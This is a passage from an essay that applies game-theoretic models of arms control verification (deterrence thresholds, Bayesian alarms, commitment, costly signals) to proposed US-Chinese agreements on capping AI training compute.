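An international agency may find this approach attractive, since it can't easily tell some of its members that it trusts them less than others. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) uses game theory to divide inspections among the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in keeping with the treaty's original emphasis on objectivity. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, makes a similar case for AI in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. He wants a pact designed for "a world without trust". The pact would make cheating easy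 enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government would find it sensible to comply.

### Three kinds of partner

The weakness of the deterrence argument is that the verifier doesn't know G or P. A leader who expects a secret AI project to win a war has a much larger G than one who expects it to produce a slightly better chatbot. Past behaviour is one of the few clues to what a government wants, so the verifier's estimates still depend partly on reputation.

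Weissenberger (1991) combined the two approaches in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, a paper for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In his model, the other party is one of three types. A complier always keeps the rule, a violator cheats and no available check can deter it, and a "deterrable" party would like to cheat but won't if the checks are good enough. The verifier doesn't know which type it faces, so it assigns a probability to each.

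If the partner is probably deterrable, the verifier should set its alarm threshold just strictly enough to make cheating unprofitable, since a stricter setting would only add false alarms. But if the verifier has slightly underestimated the gain from cheating, deterrence fails completely, so Weissenberger thinks some margin of safety is natural. If the partner is unlikely to be deterrable, the verifier does better to ignore deterrence and use Bayesian reasoning. If the partner is almost certainly a violator, the best policy is to treat every result as evidence of guilt, which Weissenberger says amounts to having no treaty. Trachtenberg takes a similar view of Russia and China.

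The model also gives a condition for doing no checking at all. Suppose there are no undeterrable violators, a false alarm ends the agreement and inspections have no other cost. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance that the partner is deterrable is greater than

f × B / (B + L)

With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, this is 0.8 per cent for the minor rule and 0.05 per cent for the important one. The trusted country's 5 per cent chance of cheating is well above both. An unchecked agreement with that country on the minor rule would be better than no agreement, but a checked one would be better still.

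The stronger reason for checking a trusted party less is that inspections cost money and expose secrets. If the verifier can carry out only a few, it should inspect where cheating is more likely or would do more harm.

### Whether the verifier will keep checking

Deterrence works only if the other party believes the checks will continue. Weissenberger points out that once a party that can be deterred has decided to comply, the verifier would be better off accepting everything the party reports and avoiding false alarms. He assumes the verifier carries out its original plan anyway.

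Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, use a game to compare a verifier that can commit to an inspection plan in advance with one that can't. When the verifier can't commit, the two sides choose at the same time whether to inspect and whether to cheat, and no equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone) guarantees compliance. If the inspected party always complied, the verifier would have no reason to pay for inspections, and if inspections stopped, cheating would become attractive again. If the verifier instead announces its plan first and commits to carrying it out, it can deter cheating with certainty, provided its inspections are good enough, and both sides are generally better off.

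O'Neill had already objected to earlier models with this kind of commitment. A verifier that has promised to accuse when the evidence reaches a fixed level may not be convinced by evidence that only just reaches it. It would then have to make an accusation it didn't believe and risk a treaty it wanted to keep. O'Neill thinks a sensible government wouldn't do this unless forced to, so his model leaves the commitment out.

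This is the main disagreement among the models, and it affects how an agreement should be designed. If governments can't be relied on to keep inspecting a partner that behaves well, the agreement needs a way to keep the checks going, such as a fixed inspection quota or an agency with its own budget. Instruments that run automatically at a data centre would also help, because nobody would have to decide each year whether they were still worth running.

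Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that when an agreement has no outside enforcer, a verifier with better technology uses it less often. Suppose a 45 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a party from breaching the agreement. A verifier whose inspections each catch half of all breaches must inspect in 90 per cent of periods, while one whose inspections each catch 90 per cent needs to inspect in only half. Fewer inspections may therefore reflect better instruments rather than greater trust.

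### What an alarm means

When an inspection does raise an alarm, the chance that the party is guilty is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

With the same inspection as before, this is about 49 per cent for the trusted country and 95 per cent for the distrusted one. On the same evidence, the verifier could reasonably believe the distrusted country guilty but remain undecided about the trusted one, which the distrusted country will see as prejudice.

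A second inspection helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first:

| Evidence | Chance that the trusted country is cheating | Chance that the distrusted country is cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Before any inspection | 5% | 50% |
| One alarm | 49% | 95% |
| An alarm, then a clean inspection | 9% | 65% |
| Two alarms | 94% | 99.7% |

A second check that finds no violation would largely clear the trusted country, but the distrusted country would still be more likely guilty than innocent. If a flaw in the instrument caused the first alarm, though, using the same instrument again would probably repeat the mistake. A different method gives better evidence, as when American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites instead of arguing about readings from distant seismometers.

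O'Neill argues that a better verification system can leave a government less certain after an alarm. He therefore thinks officials in the Reagan administration were wrong to seek systems that would produce as few ambiguous findings as possible. In his example, the original test raises an alarm for 30 per cent of violations and 20 per cent of honest behaviour, while the improved test raises one for 76 per cent of violations and only 10 per cent of honest behaviour. The other side knows the test has improved, so the chance that it cheats falls from 53 to 12 per cent. An alarm from the old test meant a 63 per cent chance that the other side had cheated. An alarm from the new test means only a 50 per cent chance, because cheating is now so much rarer that a larger share of alarms are false.

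The ambiguous alarms are a side effect of successful deterrence, and the verifier is still much better off with the new test. There is less cheating, and a clean result now leaves only a 3 per cent chance of guilt, down from 50 per cent.

But better tests don't always reduce cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, the new test halves the false alarms but catches hardly any more violations. The verifier therefore becomes more cautious about accusing. The other side notices, and the chance of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 per cent, though both sides still prefer the new test.

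### Acting on ambiguous findings

A verifier who applied the acceptance rule literally would leave the agreement after a single alarm about the trusted country, since 49 per cent is far above even the 16.7 per cent that the minor rule allows. Leaving would be a poor decision if another inspection could resolve the doubt. A clean follow-up would lower the figure to 9 per cent, which is acceptable under the minor rule. Under the important rule, the verifier would need three clean follow-ups in a row to get back below 1 per cent.

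The graduated responses that Baker and colleagues suggest for AI chips give the verifier time to follow up. A focused investigation burdens both sides more than a request for clarification, which gives the inspected party a reason to keep careful records. If doubts remain, people could examine material that normally only automated programs would see. The inspected party's own employees would look first, and the verifier could read the code if necessary. Pausing the declared chips would stop a violation on them, at a high economic cost, but would not affect hidden chips.

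The verifier may also need to respond to ambiguous evidence with a partial penalty, or with a penalty applied with some probability. Otherwise, a cheater could carry out a large violation as a series of small ones, keeping the evidence for each just short of proof. But some of these penalties would fall on honest parties, which would weaken their reason to comply.

More access doesn't always settle a dispute. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, recalls how long it took to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left, even though inspectors had unlimited access and Scuds are hard to overlook. He wants governments to accept challenge inspections as a normal way to resolve doubts. Governments now tend to avoid these inspections because they see them as accusations, so the doubts remain.

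Somebody also has to judge the evidence. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US-Chinese agreement on declaring large training runs, with a jointly run technical body to examine the records. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. For sensitive tests of the monitoring methods, a panel that both sides trust could keep the details secret but publish its conclusions and their margin of error. Daley admits that this won't work if they don't trust the panel. The arrangement therefore reduces the need to trust the other government only by requiring both sides to trust a third party.

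### Weak and late responses

Detection doesn't deter cheating if nothing happens afterwards. Ifft gives North Korea, Iraq and Iran as examples of weak responses. Under the deterrence condition, if the penalty is three times the gain, a detection probability of 25 per cent is enough when the verifier always responds. If the verifier acts on only half of the breaches it finds, and the cheater keeps its gain in the other half, the required probability doubles to 50 per cent. If it acts on only one in five, even certain detection is not enough.

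A late response causes a related problem. If the cheater pays the penalty but keeps what it gained, the condition becomes

d > G / P

and if the gain is larger than the penalty, even certain detection won't deter. A finished AI model that the cheater has already copied is this kind of gain. To catch a forbidden run before that point, Daley wants monitoring during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market.

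Governments can therefore deter cheating better without adding sensors, by responding to violations faster and more reliably. This may be harder than improving the sensors, because a penalty severe enough to deter a cheater may also hurt the country that imposes it.

### The numbers for AI are judgements

Nobody has measured p, d, f, B or L for a compute cap. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work "unclear". The 6 per cent error in Dean and Larsen's audit, one of the few figures anyone has offered, is an untested estimate.

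AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with digital records and physical access could make it "extremely difficult" to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed. That phrase is too vague to show whether verification would be good enough, because it could mean a detection probability of 90, 99 or 99.5 per cent. For the distrusted country under the important rule, 90 per cent is far too low, 99 per cent is slightly too low and 99.5 per cent is sufficient.

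The loss is at least as uncertain. Someone who believes that a secret run would give a rival a few months' lead might put L at five times B, while someone who believes that it could end in human extinction might put it at 10,000 times B. At the higher figure, the 90 per cent inspection would be good enough only for a country with less than about a 0.1 per cent chance of cheating, and no government has that reputation with its rivals. The gain from cheating is also in dispute. Daley notes that a large enough lead in AI might bring a lasting and decisive advantage, which hardly any penalty would outweigh.

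The calculation can still show which disagreements matter. Suppose experts put the chance of cheating between 5 and 30 per cent and the detection probability between 70 and 95 per cent, and agree on a 5 per cent false alarm rate. After a clean inspection, the chance of cheating is between 0.3 and 12 per cent. All of them should accept the agreement if the rule is minor, but if it is important, some should accept and others refuse. In that case, they would do better to argue about their estimates than about whether the agreement is "verifiable".

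Governments have made political judgements before about how much doubt to accept in verification. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

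### Whether checking can build trust

Passing repeated inspections should make a verifier more confident that a country is complying. If the distrusted country passes one inspection, the probability that it is cheating falls from 50 to 9.5 per cent. After two it is 1.1 per cent, and after three about 0.1 per cent, provided that the inspections are independent and the country isn't hiding its breach somewhere they never reach.

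Trust seems to have replaced some checking between the United States and Russia. Ifft says that experience with START I allowed them to inspect the elimination of weapons less often under New START. He credits greater trust and openness, along with the end of the Cold War and the closure of many bases. Weissenberger also thought that checks requiring cooperation could build confidence, and that the need for checking would then decline.

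A clean record under inspection doesn't show whether a party would always comply or complies only because someone is watching. Suppose the verifier initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its partner would always comply, a 40 per cent chance that it would comply only if inspected and a 10 per cent chance that it would cheat even then. After years of effective inspections with no breach, the verifier can practically rule out the last possibility. But the chance that the partner complies only because of the inspections has risen to 44 per cent, and that is the risk of being cheated if the verifier takes the clean record as proof of good character and stops checking.

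To tell a trustworthy partner from an untrustworthy one, the verifier needs evidence of how its partner acts when it could gain by cheating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can reassure each other with costly signals, actions that an untrustworthy state would be less willing to take. This works if trustworthy states will run greater risks for cooperation. Suppose 80 per cent of trustworthy governments, but only 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones, would open a sensitive data centre that the agreement exempts. If the distrusted country opened one, the verifier's estimate of the chance that it would cheat would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. A friendly speech would not change the estimate, because either kind of government could make one.

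Even this signal wouldn't replace a strict inspection. If the chance of cheating was 20 per cent before the inspection, a clean result from the 90 per cent inspection would lower it to 2.6 per cent, which is still too high for the important rule.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a long dispute over how often such signals work. "Offensive realists" think states must assume the worst about each other, while others think a well-meaning state can always find a signal risky enough to be believed but not too dangerous to send. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments because there was little evidence on how states reassure each other. An experiment can test the model's logic, but its players risk far less than a government that opens its military data centres to a rival.

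Trust between governments can also disappear faster than inspectors can return. Krass's study for SIPRI warned that "detente can become confrontation almost overnight". Russia, which had earned lighter inspections under New START, later refused all inspections. A verifier that relaxes its checks should therefore keep the right to restore them, along with the trained inspectors and equipment to do so.

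A state could also test its partner by reducing the inspections that the partner can see while keeping its own intelligence sources. The state would then learn whether the partner still complied when it thought nobody was looking. Under a compute cap, this would be safest to try at data centres too small to exceed the cap before the inspectors came back.
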